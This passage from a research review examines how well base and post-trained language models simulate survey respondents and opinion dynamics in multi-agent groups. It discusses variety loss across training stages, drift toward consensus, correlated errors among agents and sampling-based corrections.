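The studies closest to simulated polling compare a base model with a post-trained model from the same family. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert and colleagues did this for three pairs of open models, using 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew survey. Each model answered each question 100 times for the whole country and 100 times for each of six groups, such as Democrats and Protestants. A second language model sorted the free-text answers into the survey's four options. The researchers also asked each model to directly estimate the percentage of people choosing each option.

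The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the human answers. Assuming that all four options were equally popular gave a distance of 0.582.

| Model pair | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

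Every base model was better than its post-trained version at producing individual answers. Two of the post-trained models did worse than simply assuming that all answers were equally popular, and the third did only slightly better. The post-trained models were generally better at estimating percentages, although the two smaller Olmo models were nearly equal. So post-training had not removed the models' information about how opinion divides, even though their simulated respondents no longer reflected it.

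Post-training changed the differences between groups just as much. Base models shrank these differences to 66–70% of their human size, while post-trained models enlarged them to 201–224%. Base models were also better at reproducing which groups were most alike. They may have shrunk the differences even more than measured, because small samples create differences by chance. If two groups had the same true distribution of answers, spread evenly over the four options, samples of 100 answers from each would still appear to differ by about 10 percentage points.

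The two kinds of model received different prompts. Base models continued an interview in which the participant had just said, for example, "I am a Democrat." Post-trained models were told to give the response that a person with that attribute would give, which could encourage a typical answer. But the researchers ran the post-trained models at a temperature of 1.5, which should have made their answers more varied. Even so, the overlap in word pairs between answers was 8 to 14 times as high for post-trained models as for base models.

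### Where people agree and where they disagree

Post-training does not reduce accuracy on every question. In *SIMBENCH*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) combined 20 datasets of human answers, from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas, and compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They scored how closely each predicted distribution of answers matched the human one. A score of 100 means a perfect match, and 0 means the predictions were on average as accurate as giving every answer an equal share.

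Instruction tuning improved the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as human disagreement increased and reached zero at a normalized entropy of about 0.8, which for a yes-or-no question is a split of roughly 76% to 24%. At higher entropy, the base models were better. The answers to Pew's question on abortion had a normalized entropy of about 0.94, so this result suggests a base model would do better on it.

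Hu and colleagues explain the pattern by two opposing effects. In a statistical analysis, lower entropy in the tuned models' predictions reduced their scores by 1.74 points on average, while everything else about instruction tuning raised them by 6.46 points. They suggest the gain comes from following instructions better. Separating the effects this way is valid only if nothing else influences both a model's entropy and its accuracy, which is hard to verify.

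The result is weaker evidence for the value of base models than it first appears, because the researchers measured the two kinds of model differently. They took the base models' distributions from the probabilities of the answer letters but asked the tuned models to state percentages. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' terms, the tuned models were estimating, so the benchmark doesn't show how varied their simulated respondents would be. It does suggest that tuned models can understate disagreement even when they describe a population.

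The scoring also favours even predictions on questions where people disagree. Suppose predicting equal shares misses the human distribution by an average of 30 points across a dataset. A model that always predicts equal shares would miss by 5 points and score 83 on a question that divides people 55 to 45, but miss by 45 and score −50 on one that divides them 95 to 5. A base model that had little relevant information and spread its probabilities evenly would therefore show the same advantage where people disagree. The best base model scored only 15.9 overall, so this may explain part of the pattern.

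Liu sampled ten answers to each of 200 factual questions from each version of Qwen3 14B, base and post-trained, and grouped answers with similar wording. Many of the questions were about common misconceptions. All ten answers fell into one group on 1.0% of questions for the base model and 28.5% for the post-trained model.

The size of this gap is uncertain. Liu's checks gave conflicting results on the effect of answer length. On 50 questions, the collapse rate fell from 32% to 8% when longer answers were allowed, but on 200 questions it was still 33.5% with long answers. The rate was also much lower in other post-trained models, at 5.5% for a small Llama 3.2 and 1.0% for a Mistral. Ten identical answers are a good result if the user wants a fact, but a fault in a simulated population, because real people hold the misconceptions.

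None of these comparisons isolates the effect of preference fine-tuning. A post-trained model has usually been through supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning and often further reinforcement learning, and any of these stages could have caused the change.

### Variety after each stage of training

Researchers suspected early on that the preference stage reduces variety. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk and colleagues, 2024) found that RLHF made the outputs of an older generation of models more alike, both for the same prompt and across different prompts. Some developers have since released a copy of their model after each training stage, which lets other researchers see at which stages variety is lost.

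In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested two versions of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks. They generated 16 outputs per prompt and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens, in two sizes of the earlier OLMo 2. The table shows how much each post-training stage reduced these measures.

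| Model | Measure | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | Variety of meaning | 62% | 4% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Variety of meaning | 38% | 23% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Branching factor | 42.3% | 20.5% |
| OLMo 2 13B | Branching factor | 14.9% | 25.6% |

The 13B model was the only one in which DPO did more damage than supervised fine-tuning. In Olmo 3, DPO accounted for about 6% of the final loss in the Think version and 35% in the Instruct version.

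Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the Olmo 3 versions mainly to the data for supervised fine-tuning. The Think version, which reasons before answering, learned from the outputs of only two other models, and that stage left little variety for DPO to remove. The Instruct version learned from a wider range of sources and kept more variety until DPO. But both ended with similar shares of the base model's variety, 38% and 34%, so more varied sources may delay the loss without preventing it. The comparison is imperfect because the Instruct version's training began from the Think version as it stood after supervised fine-tuning.

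Liu reached a different conclusion about which stage matters most, attributing the collapse in answers to DPO. In a chain of models built on Mistral 7B, the share of questions on which all the answers collapsed rose from 0% in the base model to 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. But the test had only 200 questions, so these rates represent zero, three and eight questions. Liu's measurements of token entropy are more informative. Entropy fell by 10% of the base model's level during supervised fine-tuning and by another 24% during DPO. This loss is substantial but far smaller than the near-total collapse that Slocum and colleagues' formula would produce at its optimum.

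Llama 3.1 8B trained with the Tulu 3 recipe showed almost no collapse on Liu's questions at any training stage. But Ziaei found a large loss of variety in a bigger Llama's survey answers after the supervised fine-tuning stage of the same recipe. A model can evidently word its factual answers in many ways and still vary a persona's opinions too little, so results from general text may not transfer to surveys.

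Reinforcement learning need not reduce variety much. Some versions of Olmo 3 skipped supervised fine-tuning and DPO and had only reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and code. They kept 93% of the base model's variety, although their training had no divergence penalty. Under Slocum and colleagues' formula, having no penalty (a β of zero) should leave only the highest-scoring answer. But checking mathematical answers for correctness gives every correct solution the same score, so many can tie for the highest, whereas a model of raters' preferences scores one answer above the other in nearly every pair. These versions had also improved less than the Think version, answering 50% to 61% of grade-school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 93%.

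The preference data also limits what these studies show about human raters. The DPO data for Olmo 3 Instruct included comparisons judged by a GPT model, and other training recipes also use model judgments. A loss of variety at this stage is therefore not necessarily due to human taste or to what most people prefer.

On opinion surveys, the effect of each stage is less consistent. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) compared four stages of OLMo 2 7B with human answers. Post-training brought the model's answers closer to human answers on the World Values Survey but further from them on two other sets of survey questions. The paper suggests that the fine-tuning data may match some of the surveyed populations better than others. Its scores measure the overall match with human answers, so they can improve when an average becomes more accurate, even if the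 model's answers become less varied.

Preference fine-tuning therefore adds to the loss of variety, but its share ranges from very little to more than half, depending on the model and how much variety earlier training left. The effects of other parts of post-training are just as hard to isolate, and removing the tendency to refuse had mixed effects in Ku and colleagues' experiment.

### An assistant playing a persona

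Grief-Albert and colleagues' explanation of post-training doesn't depend on a particular stage. It draws on the persona selection model, an account Anthropic researchers published in 2026. A base model can continue text by any kind of writer. Post-training narrows this range to one character, a helpful assistant. When a pollster asks a post-trained model to answer as a hundred Republicans, all the answers may be the same assistant's impressions of a Republican.

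This would explain why post-trained models are worse at emulation but often better at estimation. A helpful assistant answers a factual question about public opinion with the best figures available. It would also explain the exaggerated differences between groups, because someone playing a Republican for an audience has reason to make the part recognizable.

A simpler explanation, which Grief-Albert and colleagues also mention, is that post-training only lowers the entropy of the model's answers, with no assistant character involved. Lower entropy alone can widen group differences. Suppose a base model gives an answer 60% of the time for one party and 40% for the other. Cubing the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 widens the gap from 20 points to 54, as the stereotype formula did with θ = 1. This increase is close to the roughly threefold change between the base and post-trained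 models in Grief-Albert and colleagues' study.

Sharpening instead narrows the gap between groups when both lean strongly the same way. With the same exponent, 90% and 80% become 99.9% and 98.5%, so the gap falls from 10 points to less than 2. Sharpening could therefore explain why simulations exaggerated many party gaps but showed almost no disagreement on questions such as who benefits from trade with China. It doesn't explain why estimation improves, but training a model to follow instructions would probably improve estimation anyway.

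Researchers could test the simpler explanation by sharpening a base model's answers for every group by the same amount. If the sharpened answers matched the post-trained model's, there would be little need to assume an assistant behind the persona. The assistant explanation would be more plausible if the post-trained model's answers for all personas also shared opinions or habits of speech that were missing from the sharpened answers.

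## Why do simulated groups drift towards agreement?

Researchers also use groups of simulated respondents, called agents, to study polarization, misinformation and the design of social media. Each agent reads what others have written, replies and may change its opinion. One language model usually writes for all the agents, so if a single assistant lies behind every persona, as Grief-Albert and colleagues suggested, all sides of a debate come from that assistant.

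Simulated groups often end up agreeing. People who listen to each other also grow more alike, so this is not necessarily a fault. To find out whether the model is causing the agreement, researchers need to know what ordinary social influence would produce.

### Averaging, attachment and a shared leaning

In the DeGroot model, a standard account of social influence, each person repeatedly adopts a weighted average of the opinions around them, including their own:

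x_i(t+1) = sum over j of w_ij × x_j(t)

Here x_j(t) is person j's opinion in round t, and w_ij is the weight person i gives to person j. The weights each person gives add up to 1. If everyone can influence everyone else, at least indirectly, and at least one person gives some weight to their own opinion, the group reaches consensus. The consensus is a weighted average of the initial opinions, with well-connected people counting for more.

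The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds an attachment to the opinion each person started with:

x_i(t+1) = λ × (weighted average) + (1 − λ) × x_i(0)

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the person's openness to influence. If λ is below 1, the group usually stays divided, though less than at the start. In both models, opinions can't leave the range in which they began, because an average always lies between the numbers it combines.

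Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, propose another influence for language models. Each agent has a hidden anchor, b_i, an opinion that pulls on it in every round and may differ from anything it has expressed:

x_i(t+1) = weighted average + β × (b_i − x_i(t))

where β is the strength of the pull. The table applies the three rules to an invented pair of agents who start at 2 and 4 on a five-point scale. Each gives 70% of the weight to its own opinion and 30% to the other's. In the second row λ is 0.5, and in the third both agents have an anchor of 5 and a β of 0.1.

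| Rule | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | Eventually |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeGroot | 2.6 and 3.4 | 3.0 and 3.0 | 3 and 3 |
| Friedkin–Johnsen | 2.3 and 3.7 | 2.4 and 3.6 | 2.4 and 3.6 |
| Shared hidden anchor | 2.9 and 3.5 | 4.3 and 4.3 | 5 and 5 |

If all the agents are pulled towards the same anchor, the group ends up there, however weak the pull is. Averaging only moves the agents towards each other, so nothing opposes the pull, and a weaker pull only takes longer. Agents that run on the same model may well share an anchor.

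Convergence alone is therefore weak evidence of a fault in the model. The evidence would be stronger if the group's average shifted, opinions moved outside their original range, or agents changed their opinions without talking to anyone.

### Drift towards the model's own view

*Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found the first and last of these signs in an early experiment with GPT-3.5. The researchers gave ten agents different personas and starting opinions, with the opinions spread evenly from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). In each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet and another read it and reported its opinion. All 15 topics, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy, had a known answer, and the researchers ran each topic worded both as a true statement and as a false one.

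The mean opinion moved to −1.33 for false statements and 0.52 for true ones, whereas simple averaging would have left it near 0 because the pairs were random. The standard deviation fell from 1.49 to 0.60 and 0.66 respectively. Agents that were kept apart and each asked for an opinion ten times also tended to move towards the truth. Much of the drift therefore didn't depend on persuasion.

In one run, all ten agents started fully convinced that global warming was a hoax but ended at −1.3, rejecting the claim. Under either classical model, they could not have moved at all. When the statement was instead that global warming is real, ten agents who started with the same belief, and so denied the statement, moved only from −2 to −1.2. Chuang and colleagues speculate that training prepares models to refute false claims more than to endorse true ones.

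A model's leaning also matters on political questions. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, wrote life stories for 40 Republican and 40 Democratic agents, again mostly using a version of GPT-3.5. The agents debated gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration, and rated how serious each problem was from 0 to 10. A third participant received only the instruction "You are an American", to show the model's default view.

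The default agent hardly moved, while the partisans drifted towards it. Its view was closer to the Democrats' on every topic but immigration, so the Republicans moved further. The partisans moved in the same direction in debates without the default agent, so they weren't just responding to its arguments.

Debates between two Republican agents are a better test, because there was no opponent to persuade them. Both these agents and pairs of Democrats became more moderate. Taubenfeld and colleagues contrast this with a 2023 experiment by Hobolt and colleagues, in which Labour and Conservative supporters in England discussed government policies. Discussion among people of the same party made them more polarized, so the simulation got the direction of change wrong.

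The researchers then changed the model's leaning by fine-tuning Mistral 7B on a Republican agent's answers to 100 political questions, each answered 20 times. The default agent's rating of racism as a problem fell from 8.4 to between 5.1 and 1.9, depending on how many of the model's parameters they trained. In new debates, partisan agents shifted in the same direction even though their life stories had not changed, which is good evidence that the model's leaning causes the drift.

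### Agreement with whichever statement is presented

Groups can also agree on a question with no correct answer and no obvious political side. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (Cau, Pansanella and colleagues, 2025), 140 agents discussed the Ship of Theseus, an ancient puzzle about whether a ship remains the same after all its parts are replaced. In each exchange, one agent tried to persuade another, which could accept, reject or ignore the argument, and so move one step along a seven-point scale.

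In some runs, about half the agents began at "strongly agree" and half at "strongly disagree". With both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the groups ended up agreeing with the statement, whereas averaging would have brought them to the middle. They agreed whether the statement was that the ship was the same or that it was different, so they had no consistent view of the ship. Survey researchers call a similar habit in people acquiescence, and often word questions both ways to detect it.

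The starting opinions mattered more when no agent agreed with the statement at first. In runs where 101 agents strongly disagreed and the rest disagreed less strongly, Mistral's agents still moved towards agreement, but Llama's kept disagreeing. Mistral's agents seldom accepted arguments against the statement, whereas Llama's usually accepted arguments from either side, which favours whichever opinion is already common.

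The arguments also had little variety, which makes the simulation of 140 agents a poor model of public debate. In the runs that began polarized, only 21% to 23% of the sentences Mistral wrote to persuade others were unique.

Acquiescence can't explain the results of Chuang and colleagues, whose agents rejected false statements more firmly than they accepted true ones. The two studies are compatible if agents drift towards the reply the model would normally give, which may be a correction when a claim is false and polite agreement when it is debatable.

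### The right speed but the wrong destination

*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) compared the DeGroot model's predictions with the behaviour of 20 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents exchanged messages for 80 rounds about subjects such as bitcoin, euthanasia and remote work. Their prompts stated how much weight to give their own opinion (80% or 60%) and their neighbours', so the researchers could calculate the DeGroot prediction for the group.

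The agents nearly always came close to consensus. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of their final opinions was 0.083. They also converged at the predicted speed, which depends on the network through a number called the second-largest eigenvalue, λ₂:

rounds needed to halve the disagreement = ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|)

A λ₂ of 0.9, for example, gives about 6.6 rounds. Well-connected networks have a smaller λ₂ and converge faster, as the simulated ones did.

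But the DeGroot model could not predict what the agents would agree on. When Yazici and colleagues sorted final opinions into for, neutral and against, the model's predictions were right 32% of the time, about the same as guessing (33%). The final opinions depended more on the subject than on the starting opinions. Groups that began mostly in favour of bitcoin could turn against it, while discussions of veganism drifted towards approval. A researcher who checked only how quickly the agents agreed would conclude that they influenced each other much as the theory predicts.

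Giving the agents numbers for how much weight to give themselves may have made them behave more as the theory predicts. When the researchers removed these numbers, the final standard deviation doubled to 0.165.

Pokharel and Dantu looked for cases where agents' opinions moved outside the range of the group's first estimates. They gave three agents the same list of symptoms and had each estimate the probabilities of possible diseases. In each of five further rounds, every agent saw one other agent's answer and revised its own. They ran the experiment 30 times with each model. In one run, the probability given to COVID, the correct disease, rose from 0.60 to 0.93, which was higher than any agent's first estimate.

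| Model | Runs that left the range by more than 0.10 | Variance in new runs explained by hidden anchors | By DeGroot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 27% | −0.94 | 0.13 |

The last two columns show how well each rule, fitted to some runs, predicted opinion changes in another run. A negative value means the rule did worse than predicting the average change every time. Hidden anchors clearly improved predictions only for Llama. The difference between models also depends on the threshold. If an excess of 0.02 counts as leaving the range, all three left it in about 75% of runs.

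Pokharel and Dantu estimated the anchors by fitting the equation and did not observe them inside the models. The anchors are also not necessarily close to the truth. Llama's groups favoured the correct disease in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the other models.

A group can be right to leave the range. For example, two doctors who have examined different evidence should both become more confident when they find they agree. In this experiment, however, all the agents were copies of one model given the same symptoms, so their agreement added little evidence. Real groups can also leave the range, as the like-minded partisans in Hobolt's experiment probably did.

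A simulation can fit the Friedkin–Johnsen model because its design builds in the attachment to initial opinions that the model describes. Pokharel and Dantu cite *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) as finding that agents' opinions were largely consistent with the model, but those dialogues kept each agent's initial opinion. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026), whenever an agent posts, the software reminds it of its assigned opinion by repeating the prompt that assigned it.

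### Positive conversations and positive preferences

Agents can also be too agreeable in tone. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated chatrooms from eight models with two collections of human conversations. The models' messages were more positive, contained fewer words of disagreement and resembled the preceding messages more closely. Early topics also dominated the rest of the conversation more than they did among people.

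Bian and colleagues increased the number of agents from 2 to 32, using one small Llama model. The tone became steadily more positive as the group grew beyond five agents. Messages from different agents became less alike as the group grew to four, then more alike as it grew further. The researchers suggest that each agent responds to messages that are already polite and makes the conversation even more polite.

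The human conversations are an imperfect standard because they came from pairs of paid strangers chatting online. People arguing with relatives or political opponents would probably be less polite, so the models may differ even more from ordinary disagreement. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were closer to people. The tone of OpenAI's o3 did not differ significantly from the tone of one set of human conversations.

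Bian and colleagues looked for a cause of the drift in PRISM and UltraFeedback, two datasets used to train models on preferences. In both, the preferred answers were more positive than the rejected ones and closer in meaning to the prompt. A model trained on such comparisons could learn to write positive answers that stay close to the prompt. In a chatroom, the prompt contains the other agents' messages, so staying close to it would mean echoing them.

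The researchers describe this link as a correlation. Raters may have preferred the positive answers because those answers were more helpful, and the researchers did not train models both with and without the preference data. Preference fine-tuning is therefore a plausible but unproven cause of the agreeable tone.

The simulated groups also include too many professionals, which the tone can't explain. When the models invented occupations for the participants, 27% to 62% were professionals, compared with about 10% of the world's workers. Farm workers and people in elementary occupations, such as labourers, make up 40% of workers but at most 6.4% of the invented participants. Professionals account for 52% of occupation mentions in a large collection of books, so this bias probably comes from the training text.

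### Simulations that stay divided

Chuang and colleagues kept simulated groups divided by instructing agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what supports one's existing opinion. The strong version told agents to believe only supporting information and dismiss everything else. For true statements, the standard deviation of opinions ended at 1.52, about the same as at the start, compared with 0.66 without the instruction. The result agrees with older mathematical simulations of confirmation bias, but the prompt nearly dictated it, because an agent that must dismiss opposing arguments has no reason to change its mind.

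Network structure can also preserve division, depending on the model. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) returned to the Ship of Theseus with 100 agents, using small versions of Llama and Gemma. They varied homophily, the tendency of people to be connected to others like themselves. The agents began at opposite ends of the scale, either split equally or with fewer agreeing than disagreeing.

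Llama's agents moved towards agreement when most links joined the two camps, and the original division lasted longer when most links stayed inside a camp. When homophily was lowest, agreement became the most common position even though only ten agents started with it. The DeGroot model predicts that those ten would have some influence, because if every link joins the two camps, the smaller camp has half of all the connections. But that influence would bring the group only to the middle of the scale, so the network structure doesn't account for the rest of the shift.

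Gemma's agents kept their original 50/50 split at every level of homophily until the prompt told them how opinion was distributed among their neighbours. With that information and low homophily, Gemma's groups also drifted towards agreement. A researcher who used only Llama would conclude that contact between camps is enough to end a division. With only Gemma, the same researcher would conclude that people must also learn what others around them think.

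Incentives can make consensus difficult too. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, adapted a game in which 36 players in a network must all choose the same colour within 50 rounds. Half the players preferred red and half blue. Each earned £0.20 if everyone settled on its preferred colour, £0.15 if they settled on the other and nothing if they failed to agree.

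Groups running on six open models reached consensus in 7.6% of 2,160 games. Human groups in similar experiments did so in 18% to 95% of games, depending on the conditions. ChatGPT 5.6-sol groups succeeded in 71% of 180 games, because their agents gave up their preferred colour more readily and followed the majority of their neighbours more closely. These groups never succeeded in a network of tightly connected cliques when the agents couldn't exchange messages. Some open models matched or exceeded human groups when every agent could send messages to the whole network.

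These failures are compatible with drift towards agreement in conversations, because the prompts gave the agents a reason to hold out and the game required unanimity. If each of 36 agents independently had a 5% chance of refusing to switch, the group would agree only 16% of the time, even though 95% of its members would usually choose the same colour. The same group would look close to consensus if measured by the standard deviation of its choices.

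Recent small models may also drift less in short exchanges. Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, fixed their analysis in advance and ran 448 trials with seven models. In each trial, 12 agents posted for six rounds about rules for online platforms, such as labels for AI-written content. Some agents saw only the topic, and others also saw five of their peers' posts from the previous round, ranked by other agents' likes.

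Seeing these posts made the agents' wording slightly more alike. The average similarity rose by 0.008 among four smaller models and by 0.011 among three larger ones, on a scale where 1 means identical wording. Among agents who began on a chosen side of the question, the share who stayed there was 3.9 percentage points lower with the feed in the smaller models, mostly because of one version of Qwen. The larger models showed no clear difference. The agents wrote only short posts, so longer discussions could have a greater effect.

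*From Caricature to Collective Artifact* found that other simulations become polarized because of instructions in the personas. If a simulated network is divided, a researcher therefore has to check whether the agents moved apart during the discussion or began with exaggerated opinions they were told to keep.

### Why a thousand agents can count as twenty

Adding agents makes an average more reliable only if they make different mistakes. Define an agent's error as the difference between its answer and the answer of the person it represents. If n errors have the same variance and every pair has a correlation of ρ, then

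variance of the average error = (variance of one error) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The group's average is therefore only as precise as one from this number of independent agents:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For 1,000 agents and a correlation of 0.05, this is 1,000 / 50.95, or about 20. The table shows that adding more agents soon stops helping.

| Correlation between errors | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | 1,000,000 agents |
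| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. With 20 independent answers to a yes-or-no question with evenly split opinion, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points, compared with 3 points for 1,000. These correlations are only examples, but agents that share a model also share its training text, fine-tuning and default opinions, so a correlation of zero is unlikely. Conversation can raise the correlation further, because one agent's mistake becomes part of another's prompt.

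Using several models could reduce the problem if their errors differ. Suppose five models each supply 200 of 1,000 agents, with a correlation of 0.05 between agents from the same model and 0.02 between agents from different models. The effective number of agents is then about 37, compared with about 20 if one model supplied them all. It would be 91 if the errors of different models were unrelated, but that is probably too high, since *Artificial Data, Real Insights* found that two companies' models resembled each other more than they resembled people.

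Groups that mix different models remain largely untested in these simulations. Cau, Failla and Rossetti; Jones and colleagues; and Usman and Williamson all compared models, but each of their groups contained copies of only one model.

Mixing models could also create the wrong kind of disagreement. Suppose the two agents in the earlier example run on different models, with anchors of 1 and 5. They will settle at 2.7 and 3.3 rather than agree. The group has more variety, but the agents differ because of their models, not their personas. If the first agent represents a tenant and the second a homeowner, swapping their models would also swap their final opinions. An experiment with mixed groups would therefore need to run every persona on every model and check whether the persona or the model better predicts the final opinion.

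### What such simulations can show about real groups

Simulated discussions are poor evidence of which opinion a real group will reach, or of whether discussion will reduce its divisions. Suppose a city simulates a citizens' assembly and finds that opponents move closer together. Taubenfeld and colleagues' agents became more moderate even when they all belonged to the same party, so the city's agents would probably have become more moderate without any opponents in the assembly. Bian and colleagues warn that officials planning for a public health crisis could similarly underestimate panic buying if their simulated agents discuss everything calmly.

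Comparing two versions of a simulation is more defensible, because drift that is equally strong in both cancels out. A researcher might test whether a new way of ranking posts makes users less divided. But the change being tested can also affect the drift, as information about neighbours did for Gemma. The result would be more credible if it held across several models, both wordings of the statement and different starting opinions, and if agents who never talked did not show the same change. The researcher would still need results from human groups under at least some of the conditions, because different models can share the same fault.

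The claim that more contact between camps speeds up convergence has better support, since the effect appeared both in the simulations by Yazici and colleagues and in Llama's groups. But the claim also follows from the DeGroot model, which needs no language model and makes its assumptions explicit. Language models would add more if they could show which arguments persuade people, which would require the agents to change their minds for the same reasons people do.

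The simulations provide more direct evidence about groups of AI agents than about groups of people. Usman and Williamson limit their conclusions to groups of agents. Yazici and colleagues suggest using the speed of convergence to estimate how many rounds of discussion a system of cooperating agents needs. For that purpose, the agents' shared leaning is part of what the researcher wants to measure.

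## Can prompting and sampling restore the missing variety?

The simplest corrections change only how a researcher runs the model. The researcher can raise the temperature, ask for the answer in another form or add detail to the persona, without retraining the model or using people's answers to the question. A full correction would restore disagreement within groups, keep the gaps between groups at their real size and preserve the relations among each person's answers. Most studies have tested for only one or two of these three outcomes.

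### Raising the temperature

Sampling at a temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more likely by dividing the gap between any two log probabilities by the temperature. In GPT-4o's answers to Jang and colleagues, that gap sometimes exceeded 14. Turning a gap of 14 into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 16.5, which would also turn a 95/5 split on another question into roughly 55/45. No single temperature suits every question, and a pollster without human answers can't tell which one to use for a given question.

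In free text, temperature also affects every word, including those unrelated to the opinion. If the only sensible token at some point in a sentence has a probability of 99%, and 1,000 nonsensical tokens share the other 1%, a temperature of 1.4 raises the chance of nonsense from 1% to 21%. The same temperature moves a 95/5 split of opinion only to 89/11. A reply has many points where a nonsensical token could be chosen but may express its opinion only once, which helps explain why GPT-4's answers became partly nonsensical at 1.4 in the 2023 test by Wang and colleagues. Software can discard the least likely tokens, but a rule that keeps only the top 90% of the probability would also remove the 5% opinion.

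A higher temperature also narrows the gaps between groups, whether or not the model had exaggerated them. If a model puts support at 90% in one party and 10% in the other, a temperature of 2 changes those figures to 75% and 25%.

### Asking for percentages and drawing from them

A pollster can instead ask the model for a group's percentages and use ordinary software to draw individual answers from them. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared this method with other ways of getting a distribution from a model. The questions covered American politics, values in different countries, and how likely people were to read each of 235 books.

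The table shows the average share of answers that would have to change to match the human distribution. For the third column, the model wrote 30 answers in a row, as a string of letters like ABBBAAB.

| Model | Token probabilities | Probabilities with adjusted temperature | 30 answers in a row | Stated percentages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.273 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.455 | 0.296 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
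| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.469 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Anthropic's Opus | – | – | 0.325 | 0.226 |

The raw token probabilities were less accurate than giving every option an equal share, which scored 0.363. Adjusting the temperature helped the two OpenAI models a great deal but barely helped Llama. Stated percentages were the most accurate for every model. The 30-answer method is at a disadvantage because even 30 draws from the true distribution would have an error of 0.115, but it produces a sample directly.

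These models date from 2023 and 2024, and their accuracy was modest. On the political and book questions, GPT-4's error was 0.204, compared with 0.250 for crowd workers who guessed the same percentages. Meister and colleagues consider the crowd workers a low standard, because people are poor judges of the other party's opinions and nobody would base a survey on such guesses.

The group differences could also be wrong. Simulated Democrats overstated how likely they were to read a book. They answered "very unlikely" 13% of the time, compared with 33% for real Democrats, and "very likely" 25% of the time, compared with 12%. Giving the model the group's real answers to the five most similar questions reduced this stereotype considerably. This requires an earlier survey, but not answers to the new question.

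It matters that software, rather than the model, makes the draw. In one of their prompts, Jang and colleagues told the model to pick a random number between 0 and 1 and find the option whose cumulative range contained it. The procedure is correct, but the model still has to produce the random number, and any bias towards certain numbers will bias its answers.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

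When a question is open-ended and has no fixed options to assign percentages to, a model can write several possible answers and give each a probability, a method called verbalized sampling. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, then having software pick one at random using those probabilities as weights. The prompt reproduced in *Gacha Decoding* (2026) also tells the model to sample its answers from the full distribution. For a simulated survey, the researcher could ask for five replies that retired farmers in Ohio might give, with a probability for each.

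Asking a model for a list of answers may matter more than asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared a plain request for many answers with verbalized sampling, which also asks for probabilities, and measured what share of the possible answers to simple questions the models gave. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8% and verbalized sampling 87.2%. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. When the instructions were in the system prompt, again with up to 100 answers, verbalized sampling was slightly better for both models.

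Coverage is a good measure for brainstorming but not for polling, because a list can include every opinion and still assign 5% to one that 30% of people hold.

### Rating free text by similarity

Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, argue that narrow distributions come from asking models for numbers. They work at Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs, and used 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans had rated how likely they were to buy a new personal care product. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered as consumers with matching demographics.

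When the models had to give a number from 1 to 5, they usually chose 3, while most people chose 4 or 5. The similarity between GPT-4o's distribution and the human one was 0.26, where 1 is a perfect match. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 increased the similarity only to 0.29.

In Semantic Similarity Rating, the simulated consumer instead writes a short reply, such as "I'd probably buy it." Software turns the reply into an embedding and compares it with five reference statements, one for each point on the scale. The probability of rating r is

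p(r) ∝ similarity to statement r − lowest of the five similarities

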